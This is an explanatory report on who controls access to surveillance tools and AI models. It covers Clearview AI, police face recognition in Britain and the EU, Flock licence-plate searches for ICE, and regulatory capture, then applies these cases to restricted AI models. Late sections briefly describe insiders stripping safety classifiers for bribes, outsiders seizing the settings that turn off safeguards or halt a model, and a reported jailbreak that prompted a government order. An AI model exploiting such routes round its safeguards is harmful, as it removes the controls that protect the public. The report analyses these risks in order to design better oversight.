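Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and built a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company in May 2020 under a 2008 Illinois law. The law aims to stop companies from capturing people's faceprints, the measurements that identify a face, without their knowledge and permission.

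The two sides settled in May 2022. Under the ACLU's *Signed Settlement Agreement*, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on opening its database to private companies and individuals, with narrow exceptions taken from the Illinois law. The ban also covers government employees acting outside their official duties, so Clearview may not give a police officer a personal account.

Government agencies mostly kept their access to Clearview AI. State and local agencies in Illinois lost it for five years, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*, so that part of the ban ends in 2027. The ACLU's *Signed Consent Order* (2022) states that the ban on private access "in no way limits" Clearview's work with federal agencies or other states.

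The settlement still protected people, including survivors of domestic violence. A group that helps them had joined the case because an abuser with such a tool could find a victim who had moved away. But Clearview gave up little. It said its position on private sales was "unchanged" and that it provided the database only to government agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* noted that federal agencies had recently used the database to identify people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol.

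Clearview's government business has continued since. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts without competitive bidding. The accounts were for missing-person investigations, a sympathetic purpose, but outsiders learned of the purchase only after officers had the tool. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, is also a customer. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), a hostile commentary, reported that ICE wanted to give its face recognition tools to thousands of local police officers.

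Clearview's work for governments has also helped it in court. Britain's data regulator fined the company in 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on British residents. A tribunal cancelled both the next year, ruling that Clearview was serving foreign police and security agencies, whose activities were outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. A year later Clearview was still contesting the case, arguing that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could put it out of business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

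### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the settlement by prohibiting Clearview's method. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to build a face database by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras.

The Act is less strict about live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people as they walk past. It bans police from using this in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

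- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Even then, police can use it only in a country whose own law permits it. They first have to assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit how long it lasts, where it happens and whom the police may look for. In an emergency, officers can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they have to stop and delete everything they collected. Police must also report each use to the data protection authority.

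This makes someone outside the police the gatekeeper, which neither American nor British law generally does for these tools. It also requires a particular target, so an officer can't set up cameras in a busy street to see who turns up.

The national-security exclusion is a much bigger gap. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that decided to treat a protest movement as a security threat could claim that its cameras fell outside the Act, which would then not require a judge to approve their use. The word "exclusively" offers some protection, since the Act applies if police also use the same cameras to look for robbers. But secrecy would make that second use hard for an outsider to prove.

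Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable" in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. This criticism seems too harsh for ordinary policing, where the need for a judge's approval is a real obstacle. It is fairer for national security and for searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates more loosely than live searches.

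### Who is on the list and where the cameras go

Britain had no specific law on police face recognition when Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) is still the clearest account of what goes wrong when officers decide for themselves how to use the technology.

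The software turned each face that passed the camera into a set of numbers and compared them with those for the faces on a watchlist. It gave every comparison a similarity score and raised an alert if the score passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but produces more false alarms. After an alert, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The system immediately deleted the data of people who did not trigger an alert.

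South Wales Police used facial recognition about 50 times in 2017 and 2018 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. On 21 December 2017 they parked a van in a Cardiff shopping street for eight hours. Their watchlists held 382 people wanted on warrants, one person suspected of a serious crime, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of any crime. The software found ten possible matches. Two were wrong, and the other eight led to two arrests.

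The court found "fundamental deficiencies" in the rules on who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, but it did not object to the technology itself. The force's documents listed wanted and vulnerable people, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the police could point only to a sentence about having tried the system at all kinds of events, from concerts to indoor arenas, which didn't limit where they could use it next. Officers didn't need a reason to think that people on the watchlist would be there.

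A senior officer had to approve each deployment but had no criterion to apply, in the sense used for models and chips. Approval therefore meant little more than that the officer agreed.

Bridges also won on two other points. The force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data or met its legal duty to consider equality (Tomlinson, 2020, *Case Law, R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*).

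He lost on proportionality because the judges thought the effect on him was negligible and didn't grow just because many other people experienced it too. That reasoning works if the only harm is a moment's scanning. But what worries people most about mass surveillance is that the government gains power over a whole population, even if each person loses very little.

### London's rules and its new cameras

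The court had objected to missing rules, so a police force could meet the objection by writing them. London's Metropolitan Police did so, and in April 2026 the High Court had to decide whether its rules were good enough.

One claimant, Shaun Thompson, was a volunteer working with young people at risk of violence. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson himself. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he wouldn't give his fingerprints. The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

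The Metropolitan Police published a new policy in September 2024, after Thompson and Carlo had sued, and agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The lawsuit may not have been the only cause of the new policy, since the force had decided to review its existing one two months before the claim, according to Holgate and Farbey (2026) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

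Police may now use live face recognition at crime hotspots, where missing people are likely to be, where intelligence suggests a particular person will be, or to protect major events and critical infrastructure. The policy defines who can be on each watchlist. Each use needs approval from someone senior, who must refuse it if a less intrusive method would work and must consider whether the cameras might discourage people from protesting.

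To identify hotspots, the police divide London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. They score each one on the number of crimes over three years, how harmful those crimes were and the number of days with at least one crime. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police area. At least a quarter of the map should therefore always qualify, even if crime falls everywhere. Cameras can also stand on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot, which for a single hexagon means a zone about seven times its size.

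The claimants' expert, a professor of operational research, tried to show how much of London the policy could cover. The judges refused to admit the analysis because it addressed the policy's reach, not its lawfulness. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that a broad power can still be lawful if clear rules constrain officers' discretion. The court found that the policy's rules did so and dismissed the claim.

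The new policy is a large improvement on the Cardiff policy, and an officer with a grudge would find it much harder to abuse. But a clear rule can still allow a great deal. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge was narrow and left significant questions open. For instance, the claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court didn't rule on that.

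Two months later the police announced a large expansion. They planned to attach dozens of fixed, remotely monitored cameras to street furniture in central London by the end of 2026, according to *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026). Liberty, the civil liberties group that had supported Bridges, wanted the force to stop until Parliament had passed a law.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the government's plan, announced on 4 November, for an independent watchdog, a binding code of practice and compulsory testing for bias. In extreme cases the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. This would give the public its first gatekeeper outside the police, but unlike the EU's judges, the watchdog would step in after a violation. One of the plan's limits also looks weak. Police could use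 facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present", which could be true almost anywhere in a city of nine million people.

Britain's biometrics commissioner supported the plan but wanted Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government is meanwhile spending £11 million to triple the number of face recognition vans, so use of the technology is expanding faster than the law governing it.

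### What police gain

The police have a good case that live face recognition finds people. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. More than 470,000 people walked past during the pilot, or roughly 2,700 for each arrest. If the system does delete everyone else's data immediately, many Londoners would probably accept being scanned in exchange for these arrests.

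It is less clear whether the cameras reduce crime. The Home Office reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. It doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

Better-designed studies give mixed results. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, compared 268 cities over more than two decades and linked the technology to lower rates of serious violence. But cities choose when to adopt it, and other changes they make at the same time could explain the link. In a randomised test of licence-plate readers, Lum and colleagues (2011) sent patrols with readers to some car-theft hotspots in Virginia and not to others, and found no reduction in crime. That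 experiment used a few readers on patrol cars, so it is weak evidence about today's networks of fixed cameras, which are probably more useful for solving crimes than for preventing them.

Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, argues that policing will fail if it can't keep pace with criminals' use of technology (AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). The arrests support him on face recognition and are a reason to let police use it, but not to let them decide alone how.

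### Unrest and face recognition in China

Police can use the same cameras to find a kidnapper in a crowd or the organiser of a protest. The best evidence that governments use them against protest organisers comes from China, where the state is the main buyer and no independent court controls how the police use them.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local authorities in China bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. They combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of world news, with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

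They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Comparing areas by how many cameras they had would mislead, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most cameras. They instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which the government doesn't control. Weather that normally encourages protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of face recognition than it did elsewhere.

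This evidence is clever but indirect. Areas that buy more cameras might also hire more police or censor the news more heavily, and a protest that nobody reports won't appear in a news database. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases prevent unrest.

The companies gained too. In the two years after winning a government contract, face recognition firms produced about 49% more software than before, including products for commercial customers. Government spending on political control therefore helped to fund innovation, which gave the government better tools.

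In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same team found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy face recognition from China, even more so in years of domestic unrest. American exports showed no such pattern. The study suggests that governments elsewhere want the technology for similar reasons, though it can't show that the purchases kept anyone in power.

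Because the equipment is largely the same, the purposes written into a policy matter a great deal, though none of this proves that London's cameras will suppress protest.

### Who can search a licence-plate network

The most widely shared police surveillance tool in the United States is the automated licence-plate reader, which photographs passing cars and records each plate with the time and place. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, grew quickly by selling cheap solar-powered cameras that connect to a national network, according to the University of Washington's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025).

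Each customer decides whether to share its cameras' data. If it does, officers in other departments can search it, often from the other end of the country and without a warrant. Stanley (2025), writing for the ACLU in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, calls this network a giant nationwide surveillance system. A town that buys ten cameras to find stolen cars may, by sharing their data, let thousands of officers elsewhere see where its residents drive.

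The officer has to enter a reason for each search. The network logs that reason, when the search took place, and how many networks and cameras it covered. The public learned from these logs what the searches were for.

*ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (404 Media, May 2025) reported on a log of camera network searches that police in Danville, Illinois, released under a public records request. The log contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies, as an informal favour to them, or with a possible immigration focus. Some officers entered only "ICE" as the reason. The Barbed Wire (2025) counted 307 immigration searches by Texas agencies in the same log since June 2024, including 109 by Houston police in the first months of 2025.

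University of Washington researchers found that Border Patrol had access to data from Washington State between at least May and August 2025, and that out-of-state police made many "side door" searches there. In January 2026, Florida's wildlife officers ran immigration searches that each covered more than 5,000 networks, according to 404 Media's *Florida’s Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The logs of Texas school districts also contained immigration searches (Piedmont Exedra's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump’s immigration crackdown*, 2026), and police in Carrollton, Georgia, made some of them for federal agents (Reader Supported News' *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown*).

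Flock says that ICE has no direct access to its system and that the company has ended its trial programmes with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE (Michigan Public, 2026). Even if both statements are true, ICE can still get search results by asking an officer who has an account, because the access control checks whether the person searching is a police officer, not who asked for the search.

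Immigration enforcement is lawful, and several of the police leaders involved openly defended helping with it. The objection is mostly that residents and councils that paid for cameras to solve local crimes had not agreed to this use. Some states also forbid it by law.

An automatic alert may be even harder to trace than a search. Many departments let Flock compare every passing plate with the FBI's lists of wanted vehicles, one of which targets immigrants for ICE (EFF, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, 2026). Nobody has to type a reason when a car sets off an alert, so the alert presumably wouldn't appear in a search log.

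### Officers who searched for themselves

Some searches had nothing to do with crime or immigration. The digital rights group EFF found agencies that used the network to check where people lived or to vet job applicants. A sheriff's office in Missouri ran six searches across 2,853 networks and gave "employment" as the reason.

Other officers tracked people they knew. A patrol officer in Alpharetta, Georgia, made 85 searches to track two colleagues, one of them a former romantic partner, according to *85 Searches* (2026) by the campaign site DeFlock The USA. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), compiled for a libertarian law firm, lists more than 100 incidents involving plate readers. These include romantic stalking, but also wrongful stops in which the officer may have made an honest mistake.

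A hundred incidents don't show how common misuse is. Searches by a single department run into the thousands, so the known cases could be a tiny fraction of the total, but an officer who enters a plausible reason may never appear in such a list. The Clearview settlement, which kept stalkers from buying a search engine for faces, would not have protected anyone from a police officer who used an official account to stalk them.

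Fradella (2026) argues in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System’s Architecture* that the system's design is to blame, not just some of its users. This argument is persuasive. Police have long been able to misuse their own department's records, but a national network lets one dishonest officer follow somebody across state lines.

### Whether logs and audits restrained anyone

The logs exposed misuse but did little to prevent it at the time. In Alpharetta, the officer made another search after 84 had already been logged. Officers who typed "ICE" apparently didn't expect anyone to object, or didn't care.

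Publicity had more effect. Santa Cruz, California, was among the cities that stopped using Flock after audits showed how others had used their data. Flock also changed its software. According to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data with ICE?*, the company began blocking searches in Illinois and Colorado in June 2025 if the stated reason mentioned immigration or reproductive health. In Virginia, it cut off out-of-state sharing and required a case number for every search. Since December 2025, officers everywhere have had to choose a type of offence when they search.

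Flock can do this because it runs the system, whereas Anthropic couldn't see whether military users respected its limits on surveillance. But a keyword filter mainly stops officers who are honest about what they are doing. Requiring a case number is a better check, if somebody looks up the case.

In December 2025 Flock also began to hide sensitive fields in the logs that departments receive about other agencies' searches. It said this would protect officers and investigations from exposure through public records requests, which reporters had used to obtain the Danville log. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a suspect could learn from a log that police were following a particular car. But El Cajon, California, released records of 46,371 searches with every plate and every reason blacked out, according to the campaign site Have I Been Flocked. California's attorney general had already sued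 the city in October 2025 for sharing its data with agencies in other states.

In August 2026 Flock announced further auditing controls in response to fears about police misuse (Duffy (2026), in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). These controls will help departments that want to catch officers who misuse the system, but they will do less where department leaders approve of the searches, as many did with immigration searches.

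State laws can apply to those leaders, but informal help is difficult to ban. A New York law that took effect on 25 August prohibits formal agreements between local police and ICE. La Voz reported that some departments that apparently searched Flock for ICE never had such an agreement. Two advocacy groups in the state want every search to include the officer's name, a detailed reason and a case number. An officer could still lie, but an auditor could question that officer and compare the search with the case file.

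## How control over access comes to serve private or political ends

A police officer who looks up a former partner in plate-reader records misuses a single search for private ends. Capture is a larger problem because the whole system of access control comes to serve private or political ends. AI access controls are too new to show how often capture happens, but governments have controlled access to trades, guns, phone taps and encryption for decades.

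### Why firms ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for that industry's benefit. His first example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that the industry sought a quota rather than cash because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

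Firms therefore want the government to control who may enter their market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate road carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, even though road freight grew immensely.

Voters could stop this if they noticed, but each loses only a little. The firms have a lot at stake, so they give parties money and votes. In the early 1930s, for example, railways were losing business to trucks while states were setting truck weight limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly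 carried freight long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now associate it with him. A critique in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's own figures support this criticism. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, but more than half of his estimates were too weak to count as evidence.

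### What counts as proof

Stigler thought one could infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method because almost any rule benefits somebody. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug testing (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). Large companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, but patients may still benefit from the requirement.

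Carpenter and Moss would call a rule captured only if someone can show three things:

1. a public interest that the rule should serve, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove the statement wrong
2. a shift in the rule, or in how officials apply it, away from that interest and towards a special interest
3. intent and action by the beneficiary, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

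Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney expected. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard, but they find the proof of intent and action incomplete.

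They accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem, partly because people who find capture tend to recommend abolishing the rule. In *weak capture*, special interests reduce a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with it. Only *strong capture* leaves the public worse off than with no rule or a completely new one. In *corrosive capture*, firms get a useful rule weakened, as would happen if an AI company persuaded officials to ignore a dangerous model.

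The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for it in the laws Congress has passed. That works for drugs and airlines, but no such law covers access to frontier models. It is difficult to show that officials have departed from a purpose that no law sets out.

An access control can come to serve private or political ends in four ways. The gatekeeper may have a commercial interest in the outcome, someone may have political leverage over the gatekeeper, insiders may exempt themselves, or outsiders may break into the system that runs the control. The last two can happen without any change to the rule, so Carpenter and Moss's test fits them less well.

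### Gatekeepers who compete with the people they judge

About one in five American workers needs a government licence to do their job. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares occupations that some states license and others don't. It estimates that licensing an occupation raises its wages by 15%, cuts its employment by 29%, and reduces its total economic value to workers and customers by about 12%.

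Workers bear 70% of this loss, because higher wages cover only about 60% of what the compulsory training costs them. People already in the occupation may still support licensing, since states often excuse them from the new requirements, which lets them get the higher wages without the training that newcomers must pay for. Anthropic made a similar exception when it gave Glasswing's members Specialized Access without a new review.

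These figures don't show that anyone captured the licensing rules. They also come from occupations that only some states license, so they reveal little about doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. For occupations like medicine and law, Kleiner and Soltas's model suggests that licensing makes customers willing to pay about 50% more, enough to leave the public better off. Restricting access to an AI model that is good at hacking may be more like licensing doctors than licensing hairdressers.

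The evidence of intent is much stronger for North Carolina's dental board. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state had been whitening teeth since the 1990s, and eight of the ten people on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from the service. Around 2003, salons and shopping-mall kiosks began offering whitening at lower prices.

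The board sent at least 47 official letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, and it warned mall operators about the kiosks. Its chief operations officer spoke of "going forth to do battle" with non-dentists, according to the Supreme Court's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, found that almost all the complaints had come from dentists (Rosch, *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*). Many complaints mentioned the newcomers' low prices, but few mentioned harm to customers. From 2007 the board sent letters without investigating first.

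This case meets Carpenter and Moss's standard about as well as any could. The public interest was patients' safety, but the commission had good evidence that the service the board drove out was safe. The board's members had money at stake, and they took the action themselves. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active competitors is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

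The board had no legal power to order anyone to stop and would have had to go to court. Many recipients stopped anyway, some because they thought the letters had the force of law. An AI company has better lawyers than a mall kiosk operator, but it may also comply with a "voluntary" request from the White House.

Anthropic's limits on using Fable for AI research raise a similar suspicion, but nobody has produced comparable evidence of intent. The company also has a safety argument, which the dentists lacked in the case of teeth whitening.

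### Leverage over companies that sell encryption

A gatekeeper with nothing to gain can still give in to someone who can hurt it. The literature on regulatory capture is mostly about industries threatening regulators. With AI, the government is more likely to threaten the company that controls access, so the American encryption rules of the 1990s are a closer precedent.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a longer key is harder to guess. Until late 1996, US export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, short enough for a well-equipped intelligence agency to try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible keys.

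The government also wanted police to be able to read encrypted messages at home. After the Clipper chip failed, officials turned to export licences. From January 1997 a company could export 56-bit encryption, which has 65,536 times as many possible keys as 40-bit encryption, if it promised to develop a system for recovering keys within two years. The promise did not make the exported product less useful to a hostile buyer in the meantime, but it committed the company to developing the kind of system the government wanted for domestic policing.

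The policy lasted about three years. Strong encryption was already available from foreign companies and on the internet, so the rules mostly cost American companies sales. In July 1998 EFF built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days, which showed that even the stronger permitted products were unsafe. Officials dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that autumn, and in January 2000 they allowed most exports of strong encryption after a technical review.

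In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on weak encryption left over from the export rules.

Software companies had lobbied hard for the change and profited from it, which would look like capture by Stigler's method. It almost certainly wasn't capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because banks and online shoppers needed strong encryption too. The government's use of export licences isn't a clear case either, since catching criminals is a public purpose, but it shows how an official who can grant a licence can ask for something in return. Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research, made while Fable was offline, has a similar form.

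A government could also gain influence over an AI company by buying part of it. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies, after the government bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel. If the government owned shares in one developer, it would have a commercial as well as a political reason to delay that developer's rivals.

### Insiders who exempt themselves or sell the exemption

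The people who run an access control can often bypass it. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate that the agency had confirmed 12 cases since 2003 in which people deliberately misused its surveillance systems, several of them to look up partners or former partners. One man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. Twelve cases is few for such a large agency, but some came to light only because the person confessed, so there were probably others.

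Other insiders sell access. In New York City, the police decide who may have a gun, and applicants sometimes pay private "expediters" to handle the paperwork. One expediter, Alex Lichtenstein, charged $10,000 to $16,000 per application and gave up to $1,000 of that to a police sergeant, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Officers then approved his clients without proper checks, even though some had histories of domestic violence and at least one had a felony conviction.

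Paul Dean, the second-in-command of the licensing division, approved many such applications while accepting cash, meals and car repairs. In 2015 he decided that the expediters were making too much of the money. He planned to retire, become an expediter and bribe his former subordinates, according to *Former New York City Police Department Official Sentenced To 18 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. He and a colleague also threatened to use their influence in the division to close down another expediter unless he worked through them and paid them. AP's *Ex-NYPD official gets 18 months prison in gun license scam* reports that Dean told the judge that rules were "thrown out the window" in return for bribes.

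New York's rules left officers wide discretion. To carry a concealed handgun, an applicant had to show "proper cause", meaning a special need for self-defence. In June 2022 the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected to the "open-ended discretion" it gave officials, according to ABA Journal's *Second Amendment protects right to carry a handgun outside the home*. He contrasted it with the system in 43 other states, where anyone who meets set conditions, such as a background check and training, gets a permit.

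As Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Bruen, Analogies, and the Quest for Goldilocks History* (2022) explains, the court in *Bruen* asked whether the requirement fitted the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The ruling didn't rest on corruption, and a clearer criterion wouldn't have stopped all the bribes. Officers approved some of Lichtenstein's clients despite criminal records that should have led to a refusal under the existing rules.

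The ruling did not immediately make permits easier to get, and officials who have lost the power to refuse applications may still be able to take a long time to decide them. In 2021 the police approved 2,591 of 4,663 applications, or 56%, according to The City (2023). In 2022 they approved 1,550 of 7,260, or 21%, though the stricter standard no longer applied in the second half of the year. Some of the other applicants may still have been waiting for a decision. The police have since approved more than 17,000 permits, but Straight Arrow News' *NYC training demand rises for carry permits; NJ sets application records* reported a backlog of over 8,000.

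AI companies have similar insiders, who can remove the classifiers from a customer's account or add a name to a list of approved testers. A criminal group would pay far more than $1,000 for either. No case of such a bribe has become public, but the bribery in New York went on for about three years before Lichtenstein offered another officer $6,000 per application and that officer reported it.

### Outsiders who take over the controls

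Phone companies build wiretapping functions into their networks so that police can listen to suspects. In February 2006 the Greek government disclosed that intruders had used these functions to tap about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and several ministers. The taps had run from around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics until March 2005.

The equipment's supplier had included the wiretapping functions in a software update, but Vodafone hadn't bought the separate system for managing them, so it was neither using nor watching a powerful control. The company discovered the intrusion only after some text messages failed to arrive and the supplier investigated.

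A 1994 US law requires phone companies to make wiretaps possible. Thirty years later, the government found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several of them. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the hackers had taken customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that American police had requested under court orders. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected companies.

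In Athens, the intruders used the wiretapping functions themselves to spy on the government. The official account of Salt Typhoon shows that the hackers accessed information about court-ordered surveillance, which a foreign government could use to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. But it doesn't establish that they did all their eavesdropping through the wiretapping systems.

Neither group needed to persuade, threaten or bribe a gatekeeper. An AI company's equivalents are the settings that turn safeguards off, the list of people with access to restricted models, and the system that can halt a model. If a company fails to guard these, fair criteria will not protect it.

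### Where the older cases fit AI badly

Wrongly refusing a hairdresser a license does more harm than wrongly granting one, because it takes away a livelihood rather than risking a bad haircut. With a strong hacking model, wrongly granting access could be far worse than wrongly refusing it. This weakens the case for giving access to anyone who meets set conditions, as 43 states must do with gun permits. A patient attacker can collect certificates, so a company may need some discretion to refuse an applicant who meets the formal conditions.

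*Bruen* also depended on a constitutional right to bear arms. Nobody has a constitutional right to use Mythos, and a private company can usually choose its customers. The dental board's members used the state's authority to exclude people from an entire market, whereas Anthropic decides only who may use its own product. Those it turns away can try OpenAI, at least while a comparable model exists.

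The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new trunk airlines out for more than thirty years, and a licence stayed valuable throughout. Exclusive use of an AI model may be worth much less after six months, because open-weight models catch up. That limits what a gatekeeper can gain, but the benefit may also be gone before anyone can investigate. The dentists began sending their letters in 2006 and did not lose in the Supreme Court until nine years later.

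Encryption was unusually hard to control because it is mathematics, which a programmer can carry abroad on a disk or print in a book. An open-weight model is almost as easy to copy, but someone must first spend a great deal on chips to train it, so export controls on AI may last longer than those on encryption did.

### The June order against the standard of proof

Among AI cases, critics most often suspect a political motive in the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The alleged beneficiary is the administration, which gained power over a company that had defied it. Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition of capture for industries. They accept that other interests can capture a rule, but their main example is labour unions, so applying the definition to the government itself stretches it.

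| Element | What the public record shows | What remains alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Officials wanted to keep a strong hacking tool from hostile foreigners | Whether the flaw gave attackers anything new |
| Shift away from it | The order fitted that aim poorly, and the settlement went beyond fixing the flaw | Whether officials wanted the wider promises or Anthropic offered them |
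| Intent and action | The department sent the order and negotiated its end | Whether anyone meant to punish or pressure Anthropic |

The first element is largely in place. According to RUSI, the letter to Anthropic cited "emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to the national security", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any frontier model. But the reported concern about a jailbreak is specific enough to test, and Anthropic's own comparison with other models counts against that concern.

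The evidence on the second element is mixed. The order's poor fit and the breadth of Anthropic's later promises both point to a shift, but an order written in a hurry can fit poorly even if no one has captured it. The government also lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix for the jailbreak, as one would expect if officials really were worried about the flaw.

The accusation is weakest on intent. The Stimson Center notes that the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use, and says this raised understandable concerns that officials could use safety measures to discipline companies. The clash is evidence of a motive, but Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the supply chain label, which came from a different department, so that finding doesn't settle the motive for this order.

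Trump said after the G7 summit in June that the company was no longer a national security threat, RUSI reports. The remark could mean that the company's standing depended on the president's mood. But the controls stayed in place until the end of the month, so any change of mind wasn't enough on its own to end them.

According to the Stimson Center, Amazon alerted senior White House officials to the jailbreak on the day of the order. Some people might suspect Amazon instead, because it develops competing models. But a responsible company should also report a real flaw, and Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a long shutdown.

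By Carpenter and Moss's standard, nobody has proved that the June order resulted from capture, though it remains a reasonable suspicion. The case against the dental board was much stronger because investigators obtained its complaints, letters and minutes. Anthropic ended the June dispute by negotiating, and the messages officials exchanged during those 18 days are still private.

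## Published criteria, reasons, appeals and outside review

The Federal Trade Commission proved its case against North Carolina's dental board because it could demand the board's files and had a published law to measure them against. An engineer whom Anthropic or the White House turns away has neither. But lawyers have long made officials justify their decisions, and eight of their methods suit access controls:

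- *Published criteria* keep a gatekeeper from choosing the rule after seeing who applied.
- *Written reasons* tell a refused applicant what to correct or contest.
- *A deadline* prevents refusal by silence, in which nobody says no but nobody answers.
- *Appeal to someone independent* catches mistakes and favours that the first reviewer would defend.
- *An audit of refusals as well as grants* uncovers patterns that no single applicant can see.
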